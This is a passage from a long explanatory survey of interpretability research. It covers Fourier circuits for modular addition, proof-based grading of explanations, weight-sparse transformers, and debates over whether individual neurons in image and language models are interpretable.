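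∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles, one per neuron. One rectangle gives very little information about the total area. The main point is that the neurons' errors cancel when their phases are evenly spread, which a list of 512 accurate neuron descriptions would have left out.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar arrangement in simpler two-layer networks and described it as a majority vote among noisy neurons. They also found that every neuron starts training with a little of every frequency, and that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phase grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. The algorithm therefore has a short explanation, but which neuron gets which frequency depends on the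 random initial weights.

Researchers have since questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and combining the frequencies singles out the right one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published, and found that the first-layer neurons of both formed nearly the same disc. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

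Researchers are therefore still revising their explanation of the standard example of a solved network. The revisions mostly concern how the middle of the network computes its scores, and they leave the circles and the key frequencies in place. McCracken and colleagues also do not know how many neurons each frequency requires, or why adding a trainable embedding makes a network use far fewer frequencies. In November 2026, *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* added measurements of how the MLP layer in the original network distorts the plane of each key frequency.

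### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

With so many overlapping accounts of one small network, a way to measure how much an explanation explains would help. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a bound that is nearly as high.

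Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. To find the largest number, the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, and copies whatever it attends to.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
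|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | Also that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, because the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple. Yip and colleagues used it to check their rectangles.

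Even a good explanation can leave a lot out. The shortest proof, in the last row of the table, guarantees only 70% accuracy, although the networks' real accuracy is the same in all three rows. In the part of the weights that sets the attention, the pattern in the explanation is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest one. The small deviations that remain do almost no harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three successive weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, part of a well-understood network's behaviour is random in the mathematical sense, even though its main mechanism can be stated in a sentence. ARC funded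 the work, and ARC's later estimates of average behaviour don't have to assume the worst case.

### Language models trained to have few connections

The networks above do arithmetic, and researchers had to work with whatever structure training produced. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to make language models easier to understand by changing how they are trained. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many units.

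The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

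The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects tokens with an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the string has to close. This description covers the whole task, whereas circuit tracing in large models usually explains one prompt at a time.

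Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, one attention head averages this signal over all preceding tokens, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Averaging weakens the signal in longer lists. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Long lists misled dense models of similar ability too. Correctly predicting mistakes that nobody had built into the task is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible diagram.

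Other circuits were harder to interpret. The main units of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted they could have traced it without examples of the task. Only some units in the quotation circuit kept the same meaning across the whole training set. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

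A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually. The same procedure did not give this result for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect to train a leading model this way.

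They therefore tried to connect sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, worked less well. Both models therefore represent the type of mark in ways that the bridge can match, but the two tests do not establish that the dense model uses the same circuit.

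The sparse models are also weak evidence about ordinary networks because their designers trained them to be readable. A sparse model can close strings with nine connections, but a model free to use millions may not do anything so simple. The tasks were narrow, and the researchers knew the right answer to each in advance. They expect more complex behaviour in more capable models to involve circuits too large for people to read without automated help, and they accept that such models may work "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

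## Reading neurons one at a time, in image and language models

Gao and colleagues knew what task each of their circuits performed before they looked for it. Researchers who pick a neuron from the middle of an ordinary model don't know in advance what it does, so they usually start by finding what makes it fire. They run the network on a large collection of images or text, gather the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common. With an image model, they can also start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step to increase the activation. This method, called feature visualization, produces a synthetic picture of what the neuron supposedly detects. A person or a language model then writes a short label for the neuron.

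### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Much of the early work of this kind used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Neurons in its first layers were fairly easy to interpret, but those in later layers were much harder. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, which fired for both cat faces and car fronts, became the standard example of the problem.

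In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues added evidence from a circuit in InceptionV1 in their paper *Zoom In*. A car signal appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. They used this circuit to introduce superposition.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret than those in image models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the labelling in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). One language model read passages in which a neuron fired and wrote a description of the neuron. The researchers then scored the description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. In the same year, *Towards Monosemanticity*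 examined a much smaller model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored its neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

The same Anthropic researchers had also tried to train models whose neurons each respond to only one thing. Even when they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition, each neuron still responded to several things. They explained the result with a small example. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B,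 the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The second neuron gives a lower loss, so training favors it.

The example doesn't determine which features will share the neuron, because pairing A with B gives the same loss as pairing A with C. But if A and B predict the same next word, pairing them lowers the loss to 0.35, while pairing A with C leaves it at 0.69. So a shortage of neurons can produce arbitrary mixtures or mixtures of related features, depending on whether the features have consequences in common. Which kind is more common in real networks is an empirical question.

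Shone and Dunlap list other reasons why the field moved away from neurons. Explanations of a neuron depended on the dataset researchers used to find them, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons. Most tools since then have used learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words.

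### The cat and the car again

Cammarata helped produce much of this evidence, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field misread it. He describes the essay as informal and its argument as a working hypothesis. His main claim is that neurons seldom combine things arbitrarily, and that most apparent exceptions result from poor tools, poor network designs, or an observer seeing only part of the pattern.

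Feature visualization was one of the poor tools. An October 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how it misled researchers. The algorithm only had to raise a neuron's activation, and InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the synthetic pictures tended to have whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron had much to do with animals. Researchers who saw the fur concluded they had found an animal neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at the inputs that push a neuron's sum furthest below zero, which earlier work had mostly ignored.

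Under this reinterpretation, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. It activates in response to the pointed face of a fox, flames, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

If it holds up, "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also covers images of other things and leads to predictions that could turn out false. A bare V on a white background should activate the neuron, and a fox should activate it more than a round-faced cat does. InceptionV1 replaces negative sums with zero, so later layers receive the same value for a wheel as for a blank wall. Inputs that lower the sum help to identify the shape that the neuron's weights match, but they don't give later layers a separate signal. The label also doesn't settle what the neuron is for. The classifier has no category for V shapes, and later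 layers presumably use the neuron as some evidence for cats and some evidence for cars.

The explanation of the car circuit has changed in a similar way. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace the signal and cut individual connections. They concluded that the "dog neurons" respond to any object that faces the camera head-on and looks the same on both sides. Dogs dominated the synthetic pictures because they dominated the photographs. The car's signal picks up the information that the car faces forward, then continues to later circuits, some of which classify cars and some dogs.

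This matters for superposition because if a network stores "car" across several unrelated neurons, a later part of the network must recover "car" from that particular combination. Cammarata reports that no later part does this. Instead, the neurons supply an ordinary visual property that several later circuits can use, much as the word "symmetrical" can appear in descriptions of many objects. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind that *Zoom In* showed and the only one its discoverers ever saw, and that nobody seems to have published another. This is embarrassing for an example that people relied on so heavily. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because few people looked for such circuits among neurons after 2020, and the toy networks showed that superposition can occur.

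### Retraining the image model

Neurons became much easier to read when the network itself changed, the largest improvement of any. Cammarata argues that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture caused its later layers to "overflow", and that designers have since removed such flaws to help deep layers learn, not to make them interpretable. In a model of the same size with these improvements, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network that its author mostly understands.

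This is a problem for superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1. If the last layer had been tangled because it had too few neurons, it should have stayed tangled, since it didn't gain any. But this is also the layer where one would most expect clean neurons, because it has 1,024 of them and the network sorts photographs into about 1,000 categories, leaving room for roughly one neuron per category. A language model has no such fixed list of answers for its neurons to match.

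Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. This partly answers the worry about room, since the smaller networks did have less of it.

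Leiphone describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which has no residual stream to carry information around it, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, though such a large cut should have produced neurons that mix unrelated features if that is how networks respond to a shortage of neurons. One neuron, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others, for circles, replaced a more elaborate set of circle detectors.

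It is a good experiment because it changes the quantity that should be decisive under the theory, but its choice of layer makes it a weaker test. Layer 3b is fairly early in the network, where neurons detect simple shapes, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Features that common stayed out of superposition even in the toy networks. Both theories would predict roughly ten broad shape detectors. An equivalent test for rare features would shrink a late layer that must distinguish hundreds of rare objects, or a layer of a language model. The smaller networks in Cammarata's 300-fold range come closer to that test, at least for images.

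### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata calls the process behind most apparent mixtures recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and as training continues it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron, firing for both "iy" and "do it yourself", could reasonably call it random, but each step in its development is easy to follow.

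Neurons in image models can link longer chains of concepts. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that begins with fields of yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends in one direction to other yellow things, in another to round things, and in a third to things found in such fields, including dogs. Eventually it reaches broccoli. Cammarata traces the idea to an overlooked subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper written with Goh and colleagues before they had watched neurons grow during training. Cammarata has since retrained the original InceptionV1 design, including its messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons that could be found. Those neurons also spread to related concepts.

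The weakness of such an account is that people are good at finding connections. Most of us could invent a link between rapeseed and broccoli, and probably between rapeseed and bagpipes. A plausible story about a fully trained neuron is therefore poor evidence that its meanings are related. The training record is better evidence because it shows the order in which the neuron acquired them. "Do it yourself" makes sense as an extension of "diy" but very little sense as an extension of "iy", so the story would have failed if the phrase had come before the abbreviation. The rival theories also differ on whether a person could guess a neuron's other meanings from one of them. If the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, knowing one meaning should tell you almost nothing about the others. But if neurons acquire new meanings by generalizing from old ones, a person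 who knows the main meaning should be able to tell its true extensions from decoys more often than chance.

The neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text belongs to a layer of only 512 neurons. Cammarata would expect neurons in such a small network to represent coarse but coherent concepts, yet it is hard to think of one that covers all four. The neuron's growth might reveal such a concept, or the neuron might contribute something that all four contexts need, as the "John" neuron does for the password cracker and the Gospel. It may also just be an arbitrary mixture, of the kind that the four-feature example allows.

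Knowing how a neuron developed does not make it more selective. If a neuron first responded to rapeseed and then, by sensible steps, came to respond to broccoli too, it still fires for both, and anyone using it to detect rapeseed would sometimes detect broccoli by mistake.

### Ninety per cent of what?

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, often with minor offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their neurons, and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Outsiders don't know whether the same holds for the leading companies' closed models because their architectures are not public, which testingthewaters regrets.

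These figures are for poles rather than whole neurons, so a neuron with a different clear job on each side counts as two clean poles even though it has two jobs. If 90% of poles were clean and the two sides of a neuron were independent, both sides would be clean in 81% of neurons. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, even the small remainder of 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

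A neuron appears to respond to more "related things" when the observer counts weaker activations, as the essay acknowledges. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose a Titanic neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a body of text. Its activation is between 6 and 10 on the 40 tokens about the ship, between 2 and 4 on the 160 about other voyages, and below 2 on the 800 about old machinery.

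| What the observer examines | Tokens | Titanic | Other voyages | Old machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations above half the maximum | 40 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The strongest 10% of activations | 100 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Every activation | 1,000 | 4% | 16% | 80% |

For the same neuron, an auditor who uses half the maximum as a cut-off would record one job, while an auditor who takes the top tenth would record two related ones. Percentiles are more common, which Cammarata attributes to their being easier to think about. The essay recommends using the range over which each neuron naturally operates rather than a single standard for all of them. That is reasonable advice for someone studying a neuron, but it makes the 90% figure hard to reproduce, since two careful auditors could choose different ranges.

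Counting a neuron's jobs also requires deciding what one job is, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata doubts that the answer matters much and cares more about why things share a neuron. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations, though the samples were small. This figure is more relevant to the dispute about superposition than the share of neurons with one main job, because a neuron with five related jobs is hard to label but isn't evidence of arbitrary packing.

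Tools can also introduce errors. One audit listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the words before the neuron fired as context. Cammarata finds that functions that seem unrelated nearly always turn out to be related on close inspection. Similar errors may have affected the low figures from 2023, but close inspection can also mislead, since someone who expects a connection may see one that isn't there.

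The 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same quantity. Bills and colleagues scored automated descriptions of neurons in an older model by how well they predicted activations. The audit used better tools on a newer model, considered each sign separately, and judged whether a pole has one main job. Cammarata once removed the overall score from the essay, but put it back because early reviewers felt lost without a number. As the essay suggests, the score is best treated as a rough indication of what kind of thing a network is.

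### Hunch or turning point?

According to Leiphone, an OpenAI researcher who writes as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science and thought it could turn alignment into a normal science. MIT Technology Review collected more sceptical reactions in an article of 19 October 2026, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that it would give the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand.

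Potts's description is harsh on the image-model work, where Cammarata varied the architecture, the width of a layer and the overall size, and reported the result each time. It is fairer to the language-model figures, which came from preliminary audits with adjustable thresholds, and the essay offers only a working hypothesis. The complaint that the underlying problems remain as hard as before does not depend on whether the figures are right, because even a correct label for every pole would not explain how the parts combine to produce an answer. Nanda's judgement could therefore hold even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron.

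According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded in reply that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The last concession is significant because, if much of the computation depends on particular combinations, studying single neurons could miss it even when each neuron is clean.

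### What a label leaves untested

Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron shows what is usually present when it fires strongly, but not how often it stays silent when the same thing is present. Suppose that 95 of a neuron's 100 strongest activations fall in passages about the Titanic. If the text contains 2,000 such passages and the neuron fires in only 100 of them, the label "Titanic" predicts its behaviour poorly, and anyone who used the neuron to find passages about the ship would miss 95% of them. Because labels change with the dataset, they can also leave out things a neuron responds to. A dataset without fireboats, for example, would not have revealed that the cat-and-car neuron responds to them too.

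A list of passages also cannot show what the neuron is for. A neuron that fires whenever the Titanic comes up could be raising the probability of "boat", passing information about disasters to a later layer, or adding a vector that nothing later in the network uses. Telling these apart usually requires interfering with the network. Tigges and colleagues did this in the companion paper by removing weak activations, and they also tested descriptions by prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the removal test to 23 open models.

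## Switching neurons off and predicting when they fire

A label usually describes a neuron's strong activations, so it helps to know whether the model depends on those or on the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. In every layer, a router picks a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token, and the other experts stay off. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

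The result means that most neurons contribute little on any one token. It does not mean that 92% of them are useless, because a different 320 can survive on each token. If weak activations had carried most of the computation, labels based on strong activations would have missed most of what each neuron does. Tigges and colleagues also report that a neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which together account for 6% of its activations.

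### How large is a 2.9% rise?

If the model's average loss is 2.00 per token, a rise of 2.9% takes it to about 2.06. If the damage is spread evenly, the model gives each correct token about 94% of the probability it gave before, which hardly anyone would notice. But the same average could come from much worse predictions on one token in a hundred and no change on the rest. The loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall to about 1/330 of its previous value.

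Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, raised a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually raised the loss to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers reported the rise on a linear scale, which made it look small. Bushnaq also conjectured that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits and still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. The reasoning applies to any test that relies on average loss, because much of ordinary text is easy to predict and a strong model has more circuits than it needs to predict it.

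Reasoning may be one area where the damage is concentrated. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and up sums are both negative. These activations tend to be small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest will drop most of them. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B showed its clearest pattern when both sums were negative.

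### Sorting activations by what they do

To decide how many jobs a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped the resulting small subcircuits by similarity and call each group a mode. They did not rely on topic because two passages on different topics can activate a neuron for the same reason.

A neuron might fire on a sentence about skiing in Aspen and on another about a court in Denver. Although the topics differ, both activations belong to one mode if neurons for places in Colorado drive the neuron both times and later neurons use its output to make "Colorado" more likely. If the neuron also fires on a storm warning, but weather neurons drive it and a different set of neurons uses its output, that activation belongs to a second mode. The paper has a similar real example, a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado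 mode.

Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for the large majority of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a short description can cover the activations that matter.

Weighting modes by their effect is sensible, but it gives rare modes almost no weight. If the tornado mode accounted for 1% of the neuron's effect on ordinary text, the neuron would count as having mostly one function, even though the tornado mode would account for nearly all of its effect in an article about tornadoes. The number of modes also depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same.

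A clustering method may find a few tidy groups in almost anything, so Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline. These are arbitrary combinations of activations that nobody would expect to be natural units. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the tidiness would have to come from the method or the text. The claim that neurons are special therefore requires them to have fewer modes than random directions, but this is a weak test, because the serious alternatives to neurons are directions that researchers have trained to be readable.

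### Predicting activations from a description

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described each one in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues gave these descriptions to a separate judge model and tested what it could do with them.

The judge first had to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random passages seldom have anything to do with Colorado, so a vague label such as "the American West" might do nearly as well as an exact one. Using passages about Utah instead would make the test harder.

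The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how well a description would work as a search tool. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate a neuron and 95% of those that don't, and the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its selections would be correct.

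In a second test, the judge simulated the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron they repaired:

score = (loss with neuron off − loss with simulated neuron) / (loss with neuron off − lowest loss the test allows)

The average score was 73%. A simulation no better than leaving the neuron off would score zero, so the descriptions capture a good deal about when the neuron fires and how strongly. But the score is a percentage of the damage the test could restore, which may be less than the total damage, and the simulation covers only strong activations. If switching a neuron off raises the loss by 0.010 and the test could restore at most 0.008, a score of 73% would mean the simulation restored 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

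An earlier, similar attempt went much worse. EleutherAI's article *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* describes replacing part of a model with a language model that predicted activations from written explanations. The researchers first trained a sparse substitute for one MLP layer, then simulated all its units together. The loss rose about as much as if they had replaced the layer's output with zeros. Better descriptions and the number of units involved may each explain some of the difference between the two results. Errors that are harmless in one neuron can add up across thousands, and scoring neurons one at a time does not measure this.

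In the third test, the judge used the description to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing of the three results, because a description that only sounded plausible would be unlikely to produce such strong activations. It shows that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but a neuron that responds to two kinds of text could pass with a description of only one.

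### Putting a neuron's output into words

All three tests concern when a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, started from the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context changes only how much of that vector the neuron adds or subtracts.

To find out what an output vector means, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, if someone nudged the residual stream in a given direction.

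The calculation starts with a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. For one prompt, it records how much each entry of the final residual stream would change for a small change in each entry at an earlier layer. The researchers computed such tables for many positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later tokens, and averaged them into one matrix J per layer. For a vector h in that layer, the scores are then

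word scores = W_U · norm(J h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step and W_U is the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging matters because the derivatives from a single prompt mix what a direction generally means with how the model happens to be using it there.

Suppose the stream has only two entries, and J turns a neuron's output vector into (0.3, −0.9). The final matrix takes the first entry as the score for "Paul" and the second as the score for "John". If we ignore the rescaling, adding one copy of the vector raises "Paul" by 0.3 and lowers "John" by 0.9. An activation of −2 subtracts two copies, so "John" goes up by 1.8 and "Paul" goes down by 0.6. Someone who ignored the sign of the activation would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John" here.

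The sign matters in the same way for the "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Judged by its inputs, a password cracker and a Gospel, the neuron seems to mix computing and religion. The J-lens, applied to what the neuron adds, gives a single name, "John". Both observations are correct, but they support different uses. The neuron would be a poor detector of passages about the Bible, but its contribution to the answer is easy to state.

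The neuron may simply supply the string "John", since the apostle and the program share only the name. A French prompt could test this, because the apostle becomes Jean while the program keeps its English name. If the neuron supplies the string, it should then help with the program but not with the Gospel.

### Two concepts at once

If a network packs unrelated features into the same neurons, some output vectors should combine unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence so far against arbitrary mixing, because it concerns neurons' effects on the model's computation and does not depend on how an observer groups the texts that activate them.

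The claim covers only what a neuron contributes "at once". A neuron that adds "John" when its activation is negative and something unrelated when it is positive never contributes both together, so the 1% isn't comparable to Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A list of top words also has the same weakness as a list of top activations, since a vector can push one word strongly and fifty others weakly.

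The lens can only name concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B but expected the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. For example, a model that writes the number twenty-two as two separate digits probably still represents it as a single concept. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and gives little or no weight to the clusters that produce poor readings.

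### Pushing every neuron in a model

A cruder way to find out what an output vector does is to add a large amount of it. The website *Neuron Persona Library* did this with all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, pushing each neuron up and then down, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or just under 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

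At the highest setting, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer, and the experimenters reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. No neuron contributes that much in normal use. The experiment therefore shows that many single output vectors can steer a model towards a recognisable subject, but not what those neurons do at ordinary strength. The replies were also somewhat unstable. When the experimenters reran 580 clear personas in three different batch layouts, 536 reappeared. Another language model assigned the labels, and no person has checked them.

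### Outputs in other layers, and facts in many places

Researchers had also given up on neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer. If every layer used its own code, a vector that means "John" in layer 28 might mean nothing in layer 15, and nobody could compare neurons across layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

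There is some reason to expect this, since all layers use the same residual stream and so must share a code at least in part. But the code does change between layers, which is why the J-lens exists. An older method, the logit lens, assumes a constant code by applying the model's final matrix directly to earlier layers, and its readings of early layers are uninterpretable. The qualifications "roughly" and "most" are therefore important. An approximately shared code is enough to compare two neurons a few layers apart, but perhaps not to assume that a vector means the same thing in the first layers as in the last.

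The third objection was that even a single fact involves many neurons. The review of the J-lens paper gives a standard example, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears, the MLP layers add several things the model has learned about him, including basketball and Chicago. Attention later moves the relevant information to the end of the sentence.

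Shone and Dunlap confirmed that facts are spread across neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "basketball", and "basketball" leads "baseball" by 3. "Baseball" wins only after seven of them are switched off. An experimenter who switched off each one alone would see no change in the answer and might conclude that none of them mattered, even though all ten could have clear labels related to basketball.

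This makes distributed facts much less mysterious, but they are still hard to remove. Making a model forget a fact requires finding nearly all the neurons that contribute to it, and many of those will also support other facts about the same subject. "Related" is also a loose standard. Neurons for sport, Chicago, fame and the 1990s are all related to Michael Jordan, but a list of them would not by itself show why the model answers "basketball".

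### The same cut in 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured their 92.2% in a single model. In late November 2026, the pseudonymous researchers who post as inneratom-ai measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The researchers let each model's loss rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep, instead of fixing the number of neurons to remove.

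Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three dense families.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
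|---|---|---|---|
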